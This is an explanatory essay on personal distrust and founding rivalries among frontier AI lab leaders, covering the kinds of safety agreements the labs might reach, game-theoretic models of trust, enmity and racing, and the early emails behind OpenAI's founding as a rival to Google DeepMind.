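# Personal distrust and founding rivalries among the leaders of frontier AI labs

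## The leaders, their companies and the agreements at issue

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and the people who run them know one another well. Several once worked for the same organisation. Some later quarrelled over money, control, safety or one another's honesty, and three of the companies were started at least partly because a founder did not want to leave the technology to someone else. The same people now say that their companies should act together to keep AI safe. On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four of the companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that they had put aside "years of feuds and competition". It is unclear how much the feuds affect what the companies can agree on.

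### What a frontier lab is

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training means running a very large amount of data through a network of adjustable numbers until the network performs well. It requires tens of thousands of specialised chips, which is the main reason there are so few frontier labs. Google has huge data centres of its own, but it also pays Elon Musk's company SpaceX $920 million a month, or about $11 billion a year, to use 110,000 Nvidia chips. Musk says Google would like more, according to *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (Popa, 2026).

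The American frontier labs at the end of 2026 are Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta, though the group has no sharp boundary and a lab can fall out of it. Chinese companies train models that are not far behind. Their founders have no part in this personal history, and the companies matter here mostly as competitors that any American agreement would leave out.

These companies compete for the same customers, staff, money and standing. They can be rivals without ill will, and they still trade with each other. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from SpaceX, and Musk reportedly renamed the engineers' chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete".

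### The leaders

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In August 2026, he stepped down as chief executive and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet; Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Whether Google would keep an agreement with other labs presumably now depends at least as much on Pichai and Kavukcuoglu as on Hassabis.

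Sam Altman and Greg Brockman co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Altman is chief executive and Brockman is president. Brockman took over the ChatGPT business in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). By late August he was running the company day to day, according to Parekh's *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge.

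Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He led research at OpenAI before leaving to found Anthropic with several colleagues. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, writes that Amodei "deeply distrusts" Altman. This description comes from VandeHei's summary of a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, not from Amodei himself.

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left it, started xAI in 2023 and later sued his former partners. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. Musk said in October that the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, but he had set no date, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026). Musk has more personal power over SpaceX than most chief executives have over their companies. *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'*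 (AFP, 2026) reported that on the eve of SpaceX's stock-market listing in June, he held more than 82 per cent of the votes and was chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman.

Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. He has no founding quarrel with the other leaders and is relevant to this history mainly because he recruited some of their staff. He joined them at the White House in September 2026, where, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he said the companies had agreed to several layers of audits and controls.

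### Who worked with whom

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London. Musk becomes an early investor. |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind. Hassabis stays on as its head. |
| December 2015 | Altman, Musk, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. |
| 2016 | Amodei leaves Google for OpenAI. |
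| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board. |
| March 2019 | OpenAI sets up a company that can pay investors a limited return. Altman becomes chief executive. |
| December 2020 | Amodei leaves OpenAI, as do several colleagues around the same time. |
| 2021 | Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic. |
| March 2023 | Musk founds xAI. |
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, under Hassabis. |
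| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, and Brockman resigns in response. Both are back within a week. |
| February 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. He drops the case in June and files a new one in August. |
| May 2024 | Sutskever leaves OpenAI and soon co-founds a new lab, Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had led safety work with him, goes to Anthropic. |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, leaves for Anthropic. |
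| February 2025 | Schulman leaves Anthropic for Thinking Machines, a lab under OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. |
| Summer 2025 | Meta hires a group of OpenAI researchers for a new superintelligence lab. |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI. |
| Spring 2026 | Musk's case against OpenAI goes to a jury trial. |
| By August 2026 | Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, leaves for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, leaves for Anthropic, Nolan reports. |
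| 5 August 2026 | Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive of Google DeepMind. |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower development. Musk, Altman and Hassabis each endorse the call the same day. |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a White House accord on AI safety. |
| By November 2026 | Google and Anthropic both rent computing capacity from Musk's SpaceX. |

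Altman, Brockman, Musk and Amodei were all at OpenAI from some point in 2016 until February 2018. The leaders of three of today's frontier labs have therefore worked together, and any opinions they hold of one another's character rest partly on that experience. Hassabis never worked with them there, but he is linked to Musk, who invested in DeepMind before helping to found its competitor, OpenAI.

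### The kinds of agreement at issue

An "agreement on safety" can mean anything from a signature on a public letter to a promise to hold back a product worth billions. The agreements below are listed by kind, from least to most demanding. How demanding an agreement is depends on what a lab gives up by complying and what it stands to lose if another lab secretly breaks the agreement.

Joint statements require the least trust, because anyone can check who signed and a signatory who later acts against the statement does the others little harm. In July 2026, for example, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, but did not commit their companies to anything. Pacing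 means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve, without stopping their improvement altogether.

Sharing safety information requires a lab to give up more. It tells its competitors about a weakness in its own model, an attack on its systems, or a method that makes models behave better. Disclosing a weakness is embarrassing, and the method may have been expensive to find, so a rival that shares nothing in return gains an advantage, though usually a small one. Labs may already be sharing some information of this kind. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, citing Bloomberg).

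In cross-testing, rival labs test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. The lab being tested does not choose what to reveal, because the rival's researchers look for faults themselves. They may find some that the lab had missed, and may want to publish them. The lab has to trust them to test fairly and not to use what they learn to improve a competing product.

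Common standards affect how each company runs its business. Under them, all the labs accept the same tests, safeguards or outside audits, and a lab that skips an expensive test can release its model sooner than those that ran it. The leaders' ideas about such standards overlap a good deal. By July 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but differed over the federal government's role.

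The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is hard to classify. Its single page covers the subject matter of a common standard, providing for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. But it is voluntary and leaves the companies to police themselves, so for now it has roughly the force of a joint statement. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

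Limits on pace are the most demanding kind of agreement, because a lab that keeps to one gives up time at the head of the field, with the revenue and recruits that come with it. If a competitor cheats, the honest lab may lose its position permanently. Amodei proposed one such limit around the start of December 2026, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Anthropic made that decision on its own and required nothing of its rivals, so it is not an agreement, though others might match it.

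Two practical difficulties grow as agreements become more demanding. One is verification, which means checking that a party keeps its side without taking its word for it. Outsiders can read a public statement, but they cannot easily see what a company is training in its own data centres. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators. A team from an outside organisation, such as the AI testing group METR, would have continuing access to a lab, much like an employee's, and would check whether the lab follows its own commitments. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not others follow.

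The other difficulty is legal, because an agreement among competitors to release better products more slowly looks a lot like the conduct that competition law exists to prevent. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The government could, for example, grant an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors coordinate where the law might otherwise forbid it.

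The ordering is approximate. A loose limit on pace could easily burden a lab less than a strict testing standard, and a lab with something to hide might prefer either to letting a rival's researchers in.

### Three views of what the quarrels do

On one view, personal distrust makes such agreements less likely. A leader who thinks a rival will probably cheat has less reason to accept an agreement that cheating would ruin, and will either refuse it or insist on checks the rival won't accept. If so, agreements should be rarest and most limited between the leaders with the worst history, especially where a broken promise would do the most damage. Replacing one of those leaders should make an agreement noticeably more likely.

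Others would say that money, law and competition with China determine which agreements the companies make, and that the quarrels affect only how the leaders talk about them. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* pointed to "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. On this view, five strangers in the same jobs would sign and refuse roughly the same agreements.

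Another possibility is that distrust had its main effect years ago, by increasing the number of competitors. Fear of what Google would do with DeepMind helped lead to OpenAI's founding, a split inside OpenAI produced Anthropic, and Musk broke with OpenAI before he founded xAI. Going from two labs to five raises the number of relationships between them from one to ten, which gives an agreement that needs every lab more ways to fail. This possibility is compatible with either of the other views about the present, since old quarrels might have helped create the incentives that now seem decisive. But it assumes that there would have been fewer competitors without the distrust. Meta and Google were rich and interested in AI anyway, and other founders might have filled the gap if Altman, Amodei and Musk had stayed on good terms. If the assumption is right, a reconciliation today would not reduce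 the number of labs, although another falling-out could still increase it.

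## What trust means and how much of it an agreement needs

Whether the leaders' quarrels hinder agreements depends partly on the kind of quarrel. One leader may expect a competitor to cheat, another may want the competitor to fail, and a third may only be competing for the same customers. Press accounts tend to call all of these feuds, but inspections can help a lot when a leader fears cheating and much less when a leader wants a rival to fail.

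### Trust, distrust, enmity and rivalry

Trust here means how likely you think the other side is to keep an agreement if you do. A lab trusts a competitor when it warns that competitor about a security flaw and expects a similar warning next time. Distrust means thinking this kind of cooperation unlikely, as when a lab will agree to a pause only if inspectors can count its rival's chips.

Enmity means counting a rival's gain as one's own loss, so it depends on what a person wants rather than what they believe. A founder who would give up some profit to see a former partner's company fail feels enmity towards that partner, even if he is sure the partner always keeps promises. Rivalry is competition, and it can exist without distrust or enmity. Two labs trying to hire the same researcher are rivals, but they might still rely on each other's word about everything else. Amodei reportedly distrusts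 Altman deeply, but that doesn't mean he would mind OpenAI doing well.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) treats trust as a belief about what the other side prefers. In his theory, players are either benign, and would rather return cooperation than exploit it, or hostile, and would rather exploit it. One player's trust in another is the probability they assign to the other being benign.

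The chance that a rival is benign isn't quite the same as the chance that it complies, because a benign rival may break an agreement out of fear that you will. Suppose you think there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival is benign, and an 80 per cent chance that a benign rival would feel safe enough to comply. If a hostile rival never complies, the chance of compliance is only 64 per cent. Two labs that both want an agreement can fail to reach one for this reason.

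Russell Hardin's 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness* put more weight on the relationship. He described trust as "encapsulated interest", meaning that I trust you because I think you have reasons of your own to take my interests seriously. The main reason is that "you value the continuation of our relationship" (quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records). On this account, Anthropic can trust SpaceX to keep its rented chips running without thinking well of Musk, so long as SpaceX wants the rent. Kydd's account suggests that a distrustful leader should look for evidence of what a rival wants, while Hardin's suggests giving the rival something to lose.

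One objection to Hardin is that trust, as he defines it, is only knowledge and power. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks this goes too far but agrees that Hardin's account applies only within limits. In an example he takes from Hardin, a person holding a gun to someone's head doesn't need to trust them, because the gunman is practically certain what they will do. Complete inspection with heavy penalties would work in much the same way, letting two labs keep an agreement without trusting each other.

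### Honesty, aims and competence

In *The psychology of trust*, the psychologist Joseph Forgas defines trust as a belief in someone's "reliability, truth, or ability". People can have some of these qualities and lack others, and leaders who say they distrust a competitor may doubt any of them.

Distrust of honesty is doubt that a rival means what it says. A lab might announce a pause but keep training in secret. Outside checks are the obvious answer because they reduce the need to rely on the rival's word.

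A leader can distrust a rival's aims even when the rival is entirely candid. The leader might believe that a competitor will observe a full 90-day pause, and still fear what it would do with a very powerful system afterwards. Verifying the pause would not ease this fear, but limits on how the competitor may use its systems, or on who controls the company, might.

Distrusting a rival's competence means doubting that it can do what it sincerely promises. The rival may misjudge how dangerous a model is, or let someone steal it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out that a company can break an agreement unintentionally, by failing to foresee the consequences of spending little on safety. Outside tests and technical help from the other labs would help, though technical help would make little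 sense if the worry were that the rival was lying.

### How much trust is enough

A small game shows how much trust an agreement needs. Two labs each choose whether to keep an agreement (cooperate) or secretly break it (defect). The table gives one lab's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 2 |

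Each lab prefers to cooperate, but only if the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Let p be the chance that the rival cooperates. Cooperating is worth 4p on average, and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Cooperating is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. A lab that thinks its rival will probably cooperate, but puts the chance at only 60 per cent, should therefore still defect.

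If embedded evaluators noticed cheating early enough for the honest lab to resume work before it lost much, its payoff when the rival cheats would rise from 0 to 1.5. Cooperating would then be worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), and the threshold would fall to 1/3. The lab could cooperate with a rival it trusts less, because being cheated would do it less harm. This calculation holds the rival's honesty fixed, but in practice verification would probably raise p as well, since a lab that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to cheat.

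Distrust of a rival's aims can instead raise the threshold. If the cheated lab expects the rival to misuse its lead, being cheated might be worth −2 instead of 0, and p would have to be at least 0.8.

All of this assumes that a lab would rather cooperate with a cooperator than cheat one. If cheating a cooperator is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab then does better by defecting whatever the other does, so even perfect trust is not enough for cooperation in a single round. Cooperating is worth 4p and defecting 2 + 3p, so p would have to be at least 2, which is impossible for a probability.

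Repeating the game can change that. Suppose there is an even chance of another round after each one, so that the labs expect two rounds in all. Each lab either always defects or cooperates until the other cheats and then defects for good. Lasting cooperation is now worth 8 to each lab. Cheating a cooperator is worth 7, with 5 from the first round and 2 from later rounds. The victim gets 2, and two labs that always defect get 4 each. This is again an assurance game with a threshold of 2/3. But if the chance of another round is below one in three, cheating is the better choice even against a lab that is certain to cooperate. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress would make development more like a single round. A leader who expects the next model to settle the race therefore has less reason to worry about reputation than one who expects twenty more years of competition.

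An agreement that every lab must keep needs more trust as the number of labs grows. With five labs, each has to trust four others. If a lab has 90 per cent trust in each of them, and their choices are independent, the chance that all four comply is about 66 per cent, just below the threshold of the original game. With a single rival, 90 per cent would be well above it. Labs respond to much of the same news, so their choices are not independent, and the chance that all four comply may be somewhat higher.

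### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues do the same calculation with variables instead of numbers and derive five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate. The other four are incentives: a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from being cheated, a smaller reward for cheating, and a worse outcome when everyone defects. In the game above, a one-point change of any of these four kinds lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2, so leaders who will never trust one another more than 55 per cent could still cooperate.

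Trust and incentives also affect each other. A company that visibly trusts another gives it a reason to respond in kind, and a visible loss of trust does the opposite, so suspicion can lead to more suspicion. For this reason, Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness, which can keep a mistake or misreading from starting this cycle. They also warn against needlessly hostile talk about AI development, which is a reason to take a quarrel seriously even if it is only rhetoric.

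The paper suggests correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks and about how far the companies' interests conflict, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of development to outside oversight, and rewarding high safety standards. It predicts that a close race will make cooperation harder, since a small advantage from cheating could then decide who leads. The paper is theoretical and treats cooperation as all or nothing, though it acknowledges that companies can cooperate partially and that it is often unclear whether someone has broken an agreement.

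### Building trust from small stakes

Kydd's theory also explains how players can overcome distrust. Two players meet twice, and the stakes of the first meeting can vary. If they are tiny, a hostile player may cooperate in order to cheat later, so cooperation reveals little. If they are very high, a benign player won't take the risk. In between is a range where benign players cooperate and hostile ones would rather cheat at once. Kydd found that such a range exists however low trust is at the start, and later applied the theory to Soviet concessions at the end of the Cold War. The theory would imply that an AI lab proves little by signing a joint statement, since a lab that planned to cheat would sign too, but that it might prove more by letting a rival test its models.

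Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this in a laboratory with 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates. The software paired them at random, gave each player benign or hostile payoffs, and told both players the chance that the other was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. As the theory predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first had intermediate stakes, but they cooperated far less than it predicts. Even with high initial trust and the most favourable stakes, only 54 per cent of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. With low initial trust and intermediate stakes, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate.

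Part of the reason was undue pessimism. In conditions where cooperating in the first round would have benefited them, benign players defected 43 per cent of the time. Those who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

Students playing for about a dollar a round are a poor stand-in for chief executives, who have advisers and know one another. But the distrust in this experiment was only a number the experimenters supplied, with no lawsuit or broken friendship behind it, and it still prevented agreements that both players would have preferred. A real grievance seems unlikely to make people less pessimistic.

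### What enmity changes

Enmity enters the game as a number, e, which multiplies the rival's payoff before one subtracts it from one's own. At e = 0.1 a leader would give up as much as 10 cents to cost the rival a dollar. Mutual cooperation is now worth 4 − 4e, because the rival's 4 counts against it. Cheating a cooperator is still worth 3, since the victim gets nothing. Being cheated is worth −3e, and mutual defection 2 − 2e. Working through the comparison as before gives

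p ≥ (2 + e) / (3(1 − e)).

With early detection, which again raises the victim's payoff to 1.5, the threshold is (1 + 2e) / (3(1 − e)).

| Enmity (e) | Trust needed without verification | Trust needed with verification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | no level is enough | 1 |

Without verification, a leader whose enmity is above 0.25 would rather cheat a rival than cooperate, even one who is certain to comply. The leader's enmity turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, though the monetary payoffs have not changed. Verification raises the limit to 0.4, because cheating then does the rival less harm and so gives the leader less satisfaction.

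Verification therefore addresses distrust better than enmity, at least when it works by protecting the victim. If inspectors caught cheating at once and both labs immediately resumed racing, the cheater would gain nothing, and even a leader with enmity close to 1 would do better to cooperate. Inspection probably won't be that good. Enmity also gives the other side a reason for distrust. If I know that you would enjoy my ruin enough to break any agreement, I should expect you to break it.

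### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model that includes enmity, but the model has no agreements. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

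A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Enmity in *Racing to the Precipice* differs from enmity in the game above, where e = 0 describes an ordinary selfish company. In the paper, such a company would have an e well above 0 because losing the race costs it money. The paper's e therefore mixes enmity with rivalry, and may also include fear of a rival's aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a proposed promise by AI firms to share extremely large profits. Such a promise could lower e because losing would cost less, even if the founders didn't like one another any more than before.

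Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. The reasoning is easiest to follow when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The team also takes an extra risk of disaster, but this matters to it only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when enmity is greater or there are more teams. They take more when capability varies more (a higher μ), because reducing safety is then less likely to change who wins.

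Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity has a large effect with two teams and a smaller one with five. The number of teams matters at least as much, which gives some support to the view that distrust did its main damage years ago by increasing the number of labs. But when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

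In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the outcome is safest when teams do not know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This result does not necessarily count against the openness that verification requires, since the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust when teams need an agreement.

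The model has no variable for trust, although its authors suggest building trust to reduce enmity. It assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, which poorly describes leaders with particular grudges. It also assumes that the race happens once and that the highest score always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which presents a later model of the same kind, varies how decisive a small lead is. I would not read the percentages as estimates, but the directions of the effects are plausible.

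### How danger affects the trust needed

Trust plays a minor role in most recent models, which instead vary the danger of racing or how well each side can see the other. The models also disagree about which game best describes the race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's payoff is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, much like the enmity term above. This payoff leaves out the risk of disaster, so a country that slows down loses by assumption, with or without hostility. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) focuses on that risk and concludes that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Verification then doesn't have to be perfect, because the trust needed to cooperate is always less than certainty.

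Which of them is right may depend on how dangerous racing is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which a player who always takes the unsafe option may lose everything. If the chance of that loss is below about 52 per cent, two players who each stick to one option will both choose the unsafe one. Above 92 per cent, both will choose the safe one. Between those levels either outcome can last, and trust matters only in this range. The payoffs imply that when the chance of loss is 55 per cent, a player must be about 85 per cent confident that the other will choose the safe option before choosing it too. When the chance is 70 per cent, 40 per cent confidence is enough. Leaders who came to agree that racing was somewhat more dangerous than they had thought could therefore need much less trust in one another.

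Prompted by Amodei's call for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and find a similar pattern. Each firm can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms race when risk is low, pace themselves when it is high, and may do either when it is intermediate. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their newest models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

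The trust an agreement needs may also rise after the parties sign it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries whose stock of chips keeps growing. Each month, a secret programme could catch up faster, which leaves the other side less time to react and makes adequate monitoring more expensive. In the paper's illustrative example, the pause remains worth its monitoring costs for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the pause from the start. Racing also remains an equilibrium, so cheap monitoring would produce an agreement only if each side expected the other to join.

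## Fear of a rival: why OpenAI was founded against Google DeepMind

When Sam Altman and Elon Musk planned OpenAI in 2015, they feared what Google might do if it built very powerful AI first. They distrusted Google's aims; their complaint was not that Google or DeepMind had cheated them. A rival can do little to relieve this kind of distrust by keeping its word.

### Musk, Page and the sale of DeepMind

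Musk has said that he invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk* recounts how Musk tried to stop Google from buying the company. Late in 2013, he and another investor, Luke Nosek, tried to raise money for a competing offer. Musk also called Demis Hassabis and told him that Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, should not control the future of AI. The effort failed, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

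Musk and Page were friends, but they disagreed about whether it would matter if machines replaced people. In April 2026, Musk told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for objecting (Reuters, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, 2026). "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'," Musk said.

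Page comes across as less callous in *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue. Tegmark confirms the insult, but he says Page believed that digital life was a natural next step in evolution and would almost certainly turn out well if people let it develop freely. Page worried that fear of AI would delay the benefits or lead to a military takeover of the technology.

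Accounts differ on when Page made the remark. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk placed the conversation in 2015. Cade Metz and colleagues wrote in The New York Times in 2023 that it took place at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, while Isaacson puts it at a birthday party in 2013. If July 2015 is right, Altman had already proposed a lab to compete with Google, so the insult can't have prompted the proposal, though it may have made Musk keener on the idea.

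Musk had a reason to emphasise this story in court, since he was accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its founding purpose. Their lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk was suing out of "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. But Savitt also described Google as the rival, saying that OpenAI had needed a for-profit arm to stay competitive with DeepMind, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’*.

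The disagreement became personal when Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, as a co-founder of OpenAI. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again, which would mean that Page had a grievance by then too.

### The founding emails

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails the founders exchanged at the time, taken from the court record and OpenAI's blog posts. The emails are probably better evidence than testimony because nobody was yet trying to win a lawsuit, but they are still a selection, since the parties chose what to publish.

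On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". In court, Musk claimed to have come up with the idea for OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with this exchange unless the two had discussed it before.

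Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. He wrote that a "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. But when it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Musk still feared DeepMind after OpenAI was founded. On 19 February 2016, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. On 22 February, while urging Greg Brockman to pay researchers more, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He did not explain what that philosophy was or who at DeepMind held it.

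By 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company and struggling over who would control it. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. They told Musk: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They said it would therefore be a mistake to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

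The published emails contain no example of anything Hassabis had done to justify this fear. Sutskever and Brockman worried that Musk's intentions might change once he had the power, but they did not claim that he intended to become a dictator.

### DeepMind's side

Hassabis had hoped to avoid a race. According to VandeHei's summary of Kevin Roose's book, he expected a lab governed by scientists and global leaders to develop advanced AI and to show it to the public only after solving the big problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a similar plan, as Windows Central reported. He said Hassabis meant to reach AGI first with Google's resources and then use the lead to work on safety, but OpenAI's founding ruined the plan.

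A lab with a long lead has time to be careful, so the plan made some sense. But it required everyone else to trust both Hassabis and Google, which owned DeepMind and could overrule him.

DeepMind's founders seem to have worried about Google too. As a condition of the sale, they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Isaacson writes that Page agreed to a safety council with Musk as a member. The council met once, at SpaceX, and Musk decided it was worthless. Musk and Reid Hoffman, an investor who also attended, were soon backing OpenAI, which would have given Google a good reason not to invite them again.

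A stronger arrangement apparently existed on paper. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* in 2019 that a confidential agreement gave an ethics board ultimate control over any AGI DeepMind built. Google did not disclose who sat on the board. DeepMind also spent years negotiating for more independence, but Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

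This history somewhat supports the fear of Google, because it kept control and outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards worked. It is also some evidence against the fear of Hassabis, because he had tried to limit what Google could do with the technology, which would have limited him too.

Hassabis responded to OpenAI's founding in an email to Musk on 2 January 2016, objecting to its plan to publish its work openly. The email archive redacts the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him as Hassabis. He wrote that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to a blog post on the subject and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

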